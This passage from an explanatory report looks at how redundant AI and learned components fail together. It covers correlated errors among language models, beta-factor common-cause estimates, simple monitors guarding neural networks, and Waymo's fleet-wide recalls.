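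Four models combined under the consensus rule scored 0.609, a modest improvement over 0.588 for the best single model. All these images come from one simulated town, so the figures may differ on real roads.

### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards:

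| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On HELM, 97.5 per cent of pairs of models agreed more often than they would at random, and on Hugging Face every pair did. The team also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, for 1,800 combinations. The differences between model and human ratings were also strongly correlated across models.

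Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when wrong. So did more accurate models, even after the analysis accounted for company. On HELM, the fitted equation gives about 13 percentage points more agreement when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. This may be because strong models no longer make the easy mistakes, and the questions they still get wrong often have one especially tempting wrong option.

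This is a serious problem for a voting system, because wrong votes can win when they go to the same answer instead of being split among several. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

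### The effective number of models

A simple formula expresses correlated models as a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose that N models make numerical errors with the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is:

(σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For independent models it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

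N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the formula to research on voting from 1989 and 1992. For ten models with a correlation of 0.68, the effective number is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. Adding more models barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Correlation | 3 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
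|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured such correlations for four small language models from different developers, which bet on the answers to questions. Copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68 rather than 1 because each copy draws its words at random, though from the same probabilities. Different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them would count as about 2.2 independent models.

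Adding copies of Meta's Llama model did not improve accuracy. Markets with 5 to 40 copies were right on 66 to 70 per cent of questions, and a single copy was right on 70 per cent. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, which makes the choice of words more random, lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped by about 9 percentage points.

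Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that makes a model favour answers that evaluators preferred. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. This before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the stage caused the increase. However, the test was built around popular misconceptions, which probably makes shared errors more common than usual.

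*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Spiro puts the effective number of independent models at about 1.3 out of 3, but the formula gives about 1.2.

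All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The effective number does not reflect this bias. Averaging the three forecasts leaves a bias of about 11 points, however independent their other errors are.

### What an average correlation leaves out

The effective number describes the spread of an average, whereas a safety engineer usually needs to know how often a vote is wrong. Pairwise correlations can't determine that. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two of them wrong:

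| Question | Wrong in case A | Wrong in case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 1 | Models 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Model 2 | Models 1 and 3 |
| 3 | Model 3 | Models 2 and 3 |
| 4 | All three | None |

In both cases, each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one question in four, as independence would predict, so every correlation is zero. But a majority vote is wrong on one question in case A and on three in case B. All three models fail together only in case A.

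Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, so no vote among them could have produced a right answer to those problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3 per cent. Because the count is small, the true rate of shared failure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

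Engineers can do better by measuring how a particular group of models fails. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) analysed 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 language models. They estimated the dependence between the models from half of the cases and used that estimate to predict how well committees would do on the other half. Their predictions accounted for 96.7 per cent of the variation between committees, compared with 84.0 per cent for predictions that assumed independence. The approach needs test cases that resemble real use, as any estimate of a failure probability does.

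### Independent compared with what?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that judging whether models agree "too much" requires first choosing how much agreement to expect. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, and this alone makes models fail together more often than they would if they failed independently at the same rates. The same is true of separately written programs. An analyst who ignored difficulty might attribute the extra overlap to similar training.

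To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used a method from educational testing, item response theory:

P(correct) = Φ(a × ability + d)

Each model has an ability. For each question, d measures how easy it is, and a measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the result into a probability. They applied the formula to each answer option separately so that it could also account for wrong options that many models choose. When they reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

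Jo and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the models are independent. The formula estimates how hard each question is from the models' own errors, so if all the models share a weakness, the questions it affects look hard. The researchers found almost no excess correlation when they analysed only OpenAI's models, but it appeared once they added models from other developers. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of errors look independent.

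For the HELM leaderboard, they can't tell whether the models are nearly independent or so alike that the data can't reveal the similarity. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider range of models, the abilities formed two clusters that matched the models' developers and families better than they matched subjects such as mathematics. They conclude that some of the similarity there comes from how developers built the models.

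The forecasting study also has a baseline problem, because errors measured against the same outcome are correlated even when the forecasts are independent. Suppose each event has a true probability of 50 per cent, and two forecasters independently say 30 or 70 per cent at random. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors, and each forecaster's own noise adds 0.04. The correlation is 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86, which is higher than for any pair of models in the study.

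The study's real questions were more predictable than that. The human forecasters' combined prediction had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. Unpredictable events therefore account for at most about half of the models' squared error, and a correlation of 0.77 suggests that the models also share mistakes. But the correlation alone greatly exaggerates how much their mistakes overlap.

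Other evidence is harder to attribute to difficulty alone. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models estimate quantities. The models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Difficulty explains why all the estimates for a question are poor, but not why most of them err in the same direction. Wrong answer keys could also produce this pattern, but removing the 5.5 per cent of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error by only about 5 per cent.

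The choice of baseline hardly matters for measuring how often a vote fails, since two networks that miss the same pedestrian are equally dangerous whatever the reason, but it does matter for choosing a remedy. If the pedestrian is invisible in the image, a third network won't help and the car needs another sensor. If the networks learned the same mistake from similar data, different training might correct it.

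### Training predictors that share fewer errors

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether developers with a single dataset can train several accurate predictors that rarely all fail on the same input. Their answer depends on whether an error comes from the training data or from the random seed.

If the error comes from the data, new seeds are little help. Suppose that 1 in 500 pedestrians uses a wheelchair and developers collect 1,000 random examples. The probability that none of the examples shows a wheelchair user is:

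(1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135

In that case, every network trained on the set lacks the same information. To reduce the probability of this to 1 per cent, the developers need about 2,300 examples. Cohen and colleagues prove that this kind of need for more data is sometimes unavoidable, whatever the training method. In the worst case, the amount of data has to grow in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the highest acceptable probability of all the predictors failing on a given input.

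If the error comes from the seed, training again on the same data can help. The proof requires a training method that is "pointwise replicable". This means that two runs with the same seed but different samples of data give the same answer to any particular input with probability at least 1 − ρ. (Here ρ is not a correlation.) The answer then depends mainly on the seed, so a new seed gives a nearly fresh chance of being right. If one run gets an input wrong with probability q, which must be below one half, then for most training sets:

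P(all k predictors are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

"Most" means a share of at least 1 − √ρ. If q is 0.05 and ρ is 0.01, then for at least 90 per cent of training sets, the probability that three predictors all fail is at most 0.008. For three fully independent predictors, that probability would be 0.000125, so the guarantee is much weaker than independence.

Such training also needs many examples, and the number grows roughly with 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend giving each predictor its own data unless developers need replicability for another reason. They show that splitting a fixed amount of data between two predictors can sometimes make joint failure rarer than training one predictor on all of it and using it twice. Doran and Reif's split digit networks suggest that the loss of accuracy from splitting can be small, at least on an easy task.

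The theorems cover tasks with two categories and assume that every input has one fixed correct answer. They also concern the case where all the predictors fail, whereas a majority vote among three fails as soon as two are wrong. Many developers now start from the same large pretrained network and train it further for their own task, which adds another shared source of error. If that network handles an input badly, further training on separate data may not correct it.

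## How can common causes be found and counted in a redundant learned system?

Engineers look for common causes by listing everything that redundant channels share, from power supplies to training data, and working out how each item could make the channels fail together. They then estimate what fraction of failures those causes account for, which they can do for conventional hardware with checklists and maintenance records. With neural networks, they can count joint failures in a test, but the result applies only to similar conditions. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by pairing a network with a simple channel that they can verify, provided that this channel can detect the danger by itself.

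### The beta factor

Common causes can make a backup fail even when it looks sound. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones. The beta-factor model, a popular way to account for such events, attributes a share β of each channel's failures to causes that affect every channel at once and treats the rest as independent.

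Suppose that two channels each fail on 1 demand in 1,000 and that β is 0.1. The probability that both fail is:

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.0000008 ≈ 0.0001

If the channels failed independently, the probability of joint failure would be p², or 0.000001, a hundred times lower. Common causes account for more than 99 per cent of the joint failures.

This changes which improvements are worth making. Making each of two channels ten times as reliable would make joint failure a hundred times rarer if failures were independent, but only ten times rarer in this model. A third channel barely helps, because the model assumes that a common cause disables all three. The vote among three smoke detectors would miss about 1 fire in 10,000, compared with 3 in a million if they failed independently.

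The assumption that a common cause disables either every channel or none is crude, since a real event may disable two out of four. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a study of Norwegian oil and gas installations, describes an extended model with correction factors for such cases.

### How engineers choose a value for β

Annex D of IEC 61508-6 contains a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on eight subjects, including physical separation, diversity, staff competence and control of the environment. Each "yes" adds to two scores, X and Y, and a table converts the total into β. This value is between 0.5 and 5 per cent for the logic unit, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and for the valves or switches that carry out the safety action.

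The scores are based on engineering judgement. O'Reilly's *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* describes a similar method. In one of its two columns of scores, two channels can get up to 100 points for diversity if one is electronic and the other is mechanical or pneumatic, but at most 70 if one uses a processor and the other uses hardwired electronics.

Hauge and colleagues find the IEC checklist too insensitive, because engineers usually have to improve several answers before β changes. The checklist's β values may also be too low. The team reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six installations and suggested values of 11 to 20 per cent for various kinds of equipment, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in an industry handbook.

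Even with such records, the estimate depends on how analysts count. Among 346 instruments that measured liquid levels, 54 had dangerous failures that automatic checks had not caught. Of these, 41 were single failures, and the other 13 happened in three common-cause events, which disabled 9, 2 and 2 instruments. Hauge and colleagues calculated β in three ways:

| Method | β |
|---|---|
| Count every failure in a common-cause event | 13/54 = 24% |
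| Count each common-cause event as two failures | 6/47 = 13% |
| Estimate the chance that, when one instrument fails, another particular one in its group fails too | 18% |

The last figure assumes groups of nine instruments, because the records did not show which ones worked together.

### Dependent-failure analysis

Carmakers also have to identify possible sources of joint failures. ISO's scope for Part 9 of ISO 26262 includes the "analysis of dependent failures", which can be common-cause or cascading failures. In a cascading failure, one element's failure makes another fail. For example, a program can cause one by overwriting another program's memory.

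Engineers have to examine both common-cause and cascading failures before they can call two elements independent, according to *How important is dependent failure analysis in ISO 26262*, an article from the engineering company Embitel. "Freedom from interference" is a weaker property because, as exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* stresses, it concerns only cascading failures. Two networks can therefore be free from interference and still miss the same pedestrian.

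Hauge and colleagues separate the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. For example, sand flowing through a pipe may wear out a valve, and two similar valves in the same pipe may wear out together. To prevent this, engineers can filter out the sand, or move or redesign one of the valves.

The same distinction applies to learned channels. If two pedestrian detectors are trained on the same set of images, and none of the images show wheelchair users, that gap is the root cause and the shared dataset is the coupling factor. Adding images of wheelchair users helps both detectors. Training the second detector on a separate dataset helps only if that dataset includes wheelchair users.

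### What two perception networks can share

Suppose a car has two networks for detecting pedestrians, and it brakes if either detects one. An analyst would start with the training data. Developers can find overlaps by tracing where the images came from, searching for duplicates and checking which groups of people are missing from both sets. They can separate the networks by having different teams collect images in different places.

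Two teams may train their networks on different images but follow the same labelling rules. If the rules say to label only people on foot, both networks learn to ignore wheelchair users. Both networks can also learn the same mistakes if developers use one older network to label both datasets. Developers can look for such mistakes by asking outsiders to label a sample without seeing the rules, then examining where the new labels differ from the originals. Separately written rules would help, although both sets of rules still have to serve the same safety requirement.

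A shared pretrained model can also pass its weaknesses on to both networks. Developers can replace the pretrained model in one channel and see whether joint failures become rarer. But pretrained models from different companies may have learned from many of the same internet images.

A bug in the training framework, or in the compiler that translates the networks for the car's chip, can cause faults in both channels. This is one of the easier common causes to detect, because engineers can run the same parameters through a second framework or compiler, and the outputs should agree apart from rounding. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using different development tools for different channels.

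The channels may share a sensor. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) gives the example of two networks that use one camera, so a corrupted image may make both fail. Engineers can test for this by covering the lens or freezing the picture. Each channel needs its own sensor and its own processing of the sensor's data. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, that resulted from a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from sensor data. That software had no diverse backup.

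Separate cameras can fail together because they are exposed to the same weather and lighting. Engineers can detect this influence by sorting the joint failures by fog, rain and darkness. Using radar in one channel reduces the dependence, because fog affects radar much less than it affects cameras. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* concludes that using different sensor principles can reduce the factors behind shared performance insufficiencies but can't eliminate them.

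The definition of the conditions of use is harder to check. If it rules out pedestrians on motorways, developers may leave them out of both training sets, and testers may leave them out of the test. No test result will then reveal the gap, so engineers have to compare the definition with accident reports and recordings of ordinary journeys. A second team could also write its own list of conditions before seeing the first team's.

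Finally, retraining can create new joint failures. Bloomfield and colleagues took a network that classified computer communications as harmless or as attacks and retrained it on twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but it got 784 cases wrong that it had previously got right. On these figures, it must have corrected about 3,000 others.

That is a good exchange for a single network, but in a redundant system the other channel might also get some of the 784 cases wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that retraining a camera network could remove its ability to cover for a weakness in a lidar channel, which measures distance with laser pulses, although they did not test this. If developers retrain both channels together on the same new images, the networks may also become more alike. It is safer to retrain one channel at a time and repeat the test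 for joint failures after every update.

### Can engineers estimate β for networks?

The IEC checklist is a poor basis for an estimate because IEC (2010) describes Annex D as a method for "hardware-related" common-cause failures. Separate cables and circuit boards don't fix a shared gap in the training images. A more relevant question, from O'Reilly's *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria*, is whether separate people developed the channels from separate requirements without communicating. But two teams could meet all of these conditions and still download the same pretrained model.

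The checklist's highest value of β, 10 per cent in the IEC table, is also too low for some networks. In the digit-reading experiment, when one of two fully connected networks misread an image, the other also misread it about 80 per cent of the time. For two convolutional networks, the figure was about half.

Engineers can instead estimate β by counting failures in a test and dividing the number of joint failures by the number of failures in one channel. If each network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, a test of 200,000 separate encounters will produce about 200 misses by each. If 20 of them are joint, the estimate for β is 10 per cent, and the true value could plausibly lie between 7 and 15 per cent. Even if none were joint, the engineers could say with 95 per cent confidence only that β was below about 1.5 per cent.

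Such an estimate depends heavily on the mix of conditions, because some inputs are hard for both networks. Suppose that in clear weather each network misses 0.1 per cent of pedestrians, and a tenth of those misses are joint. In fog each misses 5 per cent, and six-tenths of the misses are joint:

| Encounters in fog | One network misses | Both networks miss | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0.10 |
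| 1% | 0.15% | 0.04% | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.59% | 0.31% | 0.52 |

The networks are the same in every row. A carmaker that measured β in a dry region and used it for a foggy one would underestimate joint failures, both because each network fails more often in fog and because a larger share of the failures coincide.

Engineers use β for hardware because experience with other installations lets them predict joint failures they have not observed in their own. Nobody has shown that a value measured for one pair of networks applies to another. If engineers must run both networks on a large realistic test anyway, they can measure the joint failure probability directly and do not need β. Gottschalk and colleagues similarly conclude that redundancy does not necessarily solve the problem of testing a driverless car, partly because developers need data to prove that the correlation is low.

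A rough β is still useful early in a design. If the system meets its target with a β of 0.1 but not with 0.5, the design relies on an assumption about the networks that only a test can support.

### A channel that is possibly perfect

Another approach is to make the second channel so simple that it may contain no dangerous design faults. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea partly from the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The plant's primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. The secondary system is hardwired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor.

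Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. B is "perfect" if it will never fail dangerously because of its design, however long it operates. Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware breakdowns out of the calculation. The argument then has four steps:

1. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is not perfect.
2. The system fails only if both channels fail, which is impossible if B is perfect.
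3. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed property that does not vary from one demand to the next. If p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on this demand.

It follows that:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. Engineers can multiply the two numbers because the calculation already assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails, so it doesn't matter which demands are hard. They could not multiply the failure probabilities of two complex channels, because some demands are hard for both.

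In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and assessors' doubts about them may be linked. For example, if A fails in a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, an assessor may suspect that B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a common fault defeats both channels:

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for C, which is also the limit British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. With the earlier numbers, the total is about 0.00002. If engineers reduced both p_A and p_B to 0.0001, their product would fall to 0.00000001, but the total would still be just above 0.00001, because common causes limit how low it can go, as they do in the beta-factor model.

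p_B is the hardest figure to justify. Assessors can base it on the channel's simplicity, extensive testing and mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. A single design failure in the final tests proves that the channel is imperfect, and the engineers then have to replace it. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later examined a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

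### Monitors that check the wrong thing

Many systems cannot shut down as a reactor can. An aircraft may instead have a simple monitor that checks the complex channel and raises an alarm when it detects unsafe behaviour. Littlewood and Rushby extend their argument to this arrangement but warn that the protection from even a perfect monitor is limited by the properties it checks.

In 1997, an Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls and rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. As its designers had specified, a monitor treated any roll above that rate as implausible data, inferred that a data connection had failed, and triggered a reset. The pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

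A monitor can also share a mistaken rule with the system it checks. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of fuel transfer could not send its commands, but the system still rated it healthier than its partner. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby regard this as essentially a common-cause failure that began with a flawed idea of how to judge a computer's health.

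### Can a simple monitor guard a neural network?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply this approach to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They would trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler guards, preferably conventional ones that engineers can verify. Their later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), describes learned components as untrusted black boxes that something external must check while they run.

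This works well when checking is easier than doing the task. The ISO/IEC technical report covers conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. For example, a robot arm controlled by a neural network could stand behind a light curtain that cuts its power when anyone breaks the beam. The curtain does not need to recognise a person or predict what the arm will do, so engineers can make it simple enough to verify.

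The main objection is that a simple channel may be unable to check what the network perceives. A conventional program can calculate whether a car has enough room to stop before it reaches a pedestrian, but it needs input showing that the pedestrian is there. If that input comes from the network's model of the surroundings and the network has missed the pedestrian, the program will miss the pedestrian too. Bloomfield and Rushby identify such a shared model as a common cause.

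A guard with its own sensor avoids this dependence. It might use radar to brake for any large object directly ahead. But such a crude guard can miss a child about to step into the road from beside a parked van, and if engineers make it more sensitive, it will brake for harmless objects. In tests of an experimental golf cart, Bloomfield and colleagues found that a lidar monitor could not always detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot.

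Suppose that the network fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and that only 60 per cent of those failures involve the kind of object the guard can detect. If the probability that the guard is imperfect is 0.01, the bound becomes:

0.4 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0004

This is 40 times the 0.00001 for a guard that covers every case. Proving the guard's program correct would hardly lower the number, because nearly all the remaining failures are ones the guard can't detect. Littlewood and Rushby accept this limit. How well a monitored property matches the real danger varies from one demand to the next, so engineers have to measure it as a reliability and can't include it in the claim of perfection.

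Crude guards are still useful despite this objection, since preventing 60 per cent of the network's dangerous failures is a large gain. But the objection means that the Littlewood–Rushby formula cannot justify a very low failure probability for a pedestrian detector.

Engineers could use a second neural network as the guard, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that perception may require this. The system then has two learned channels again, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that such channels fail independently. One of their proposals is to divide the conditions of use into small parts called "micro-ODDs" (ODD stands for operational design domain). In the fog example, engineers could then assess the two networks specifically in fog, instead of relying on an average taken mostly over clear days, and have the car slow down or hand over control in those conditions.

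## What changes when every deployed copy has the same fault?

A shared fault can make many copies fail at once, though it doesn't change how many failures a fleet should expect on average. Whether they fail together depends on how the triggering input reaches them. Identical cars that meet it at different times and places still fail one at a time, but a citywide power cut can affect hundreds within minutes. When companies use the same model to screen applicants, one mistake can shut an applicant out of all of them. Identical copies also let a manufacturer repair a whole fleet with one update, but recent robotaxi recalls suggest that such updates don't always remove the fault.

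### The same average, a different spread

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Suppose that each car in a fleet of this size has a probability of 0.001 of failing on any given day. This figure is invented. The expected number of failures is then:

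4,488 × 0.001 ≈ 4.5 a day

This holds whether or not the failures are independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day departs from the average, does depend on it. If the cars fail independently, it is:

√(N × p × (1 − p)) = √(4,488 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 2.1

If instead all the cars fail together on one day in 1,000 and none fail on the other days, it is:

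N × √(p × (1 − p)) ≈ 142

Between these extremes, if the failures of any two cars have correlation ρ, the standard deviation is √(1 + (N − 1)ρ) times the figure for independent failures. A correlation of 0.01 is too weak to notice by comparing two cars, but it raises the standard deviation from 2.1 to about 14 because a fleet of 4,488 contains about ten million pairs.

For some kinds of harm, it hardly matters whether failures happen all at once or over a long period. If each failure scratches a bumper, 4,488 scratches in one day cost about as much to repair as the same number over 1,000 days. Simultaneous failures do more harm when they use up something limited, such as tow trucks, remote staff or the street space that fire engines need.

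### A shared fault needs a shared trigger

Identical cars don't necessarily fail together. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, self-driving safety expert Phil Koopman asks what a robotaxi would do about a student wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it. If the software mistakes the shirt for a road sign, every car in the fleet has the fault, but only a car that meets such a student fails. Students in Phoenix and Miami choose their clothes separately, so the failures are close to independent even though they come from the same systematic fault.

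A power cut is different because it reaches many cars at the same moment. The table compares three fleets with the same average. In the second, an event in one city stops 500 cars at a time, about once every 111 days:

| How the failures arrive | Average per day | Standard deviation | Days without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each car meets the trigger separately | 4.5 | 2.1 | 1% |
| A city event stops 500 cars | 4.5 | 47 | 99.1% |
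| All 4,488 cars fail together | 4.5 | 142 | 99.9% |

An operator who watched the second fleet for a month would probably see no failures and might conclude that it was the safest of the three. The first fleet would have produced about 135 failures by then, enough for its engineers to notice a problem.

Real incidents can be heavily clustered. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes 13 cars that entered freeway construction zones. One did so on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May, so 12 of the 13 entries fell on two days. Most likely, several cars met the same closure, or closures with similar layouts.

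### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But Fortune reported that some cars stopped in front of dark intersections and others in the middle, so traffic had to swerve around them. One resident counted five stopped at a single intersection. Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

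Koopman called the blockage an "operational management failure" and told Fortune that it did not appear to be a failure of the cars' software. Robotaxis generally stop and request help from a remote employee when their software has low confidence about what to do. Koopman said Waymo could not handle so many requests at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

A remote assistance system can be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once. Suppose a company has 50 remote assistants, and each needs five minutes to understand a car's situation and resolve it. With four or five requests a day, every car gets help immediately. If 500 cars ask at once, the last 50 wait 45 minutes before anyone looks at them. To clear all 500 in ten minutes, the company would need 250 assistants, nearly all of them idle on an ordinary day.

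Koopman's diagnosis is convincing but incomplete. Stopping to request help may be sensible for any one car, but the shared software also determines when each car does so, and therefore how many request help at once. Cars that requested help less often at dark traffic lights would have needed fewer assistants, though they might also have made more dangerous mistakes. Either way, the failure is systematic under IEC 61508, because hiring more assistants or suspending the service earlier would mean changing operating procedures.

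### Two recalls over closed freeway lanes

A recall of a robotaxi's software usually means that the company updates its own cars remotely and reports this to the regulator. Waymo's June 2026 recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The later dates below come from Rivers, from Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, and from Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*:

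| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into work zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software of every affected car, and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
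| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more cases involve closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo recalls all 4,488 cars, with the final remedy still in development |

Waymo said the closed-lane cases in the November recall caused no collisions or injuries. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company stopped freeway driving in every market, although California's order applied only within the state.

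A second recall on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

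### Why an update may not remove the fault

The freeway record doesn't prove that the June update failed. The update was meant to improve how the cars recognise construction zones, give those zones priority over other hazards and slow the cars down when they might be in one. It may have done all of this for the kinds of closures that caused trouble in spring, while the software still failed on differently marked ones in autumn. The cars may also have driven more miles on freeways, or a later release may have undone part of the repair. Without mileage figures and a cause for each case, outsiders can't tell which of these explanations apply.

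Clustering also makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. Waymo's 13 spring entries fell within 38 days, or about one every three days. If they had been independent, the 3/p rule for tests without a failure would require nine days without an entry to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen. But the entries happened on only three days. If each of those days counts as one event, the fleet needs 38 days without another event. Accounting for the restrictions on freeway driving would shorten both periods somewhat.

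The autumn cases began on 1 October, 98 days after freeway driving resumed. If no such cases occurred over the summer, the fleet had passed the stricter test more than twice over before cars entered closed lanes again. The operational profile may have changed in the meantime.

An earlier recall shows how a single release can introduce a fault into a whole fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 Waymo cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A long-standing feature kept the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and moved the car.

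Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the update. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a count of violations, because a citation requires someone to notice the car and report it.

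Developers usually respond to a failure by training on more examples of the situation, but Koopman suspects a more general difficulty that may stop this from working. Koopman speculates that the reason may be end-to-end learning, where one network handles everything from the camera image to the steering. Such a network can learn sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but developers may struggle to find the training data that would remove one unwanted behaviour.

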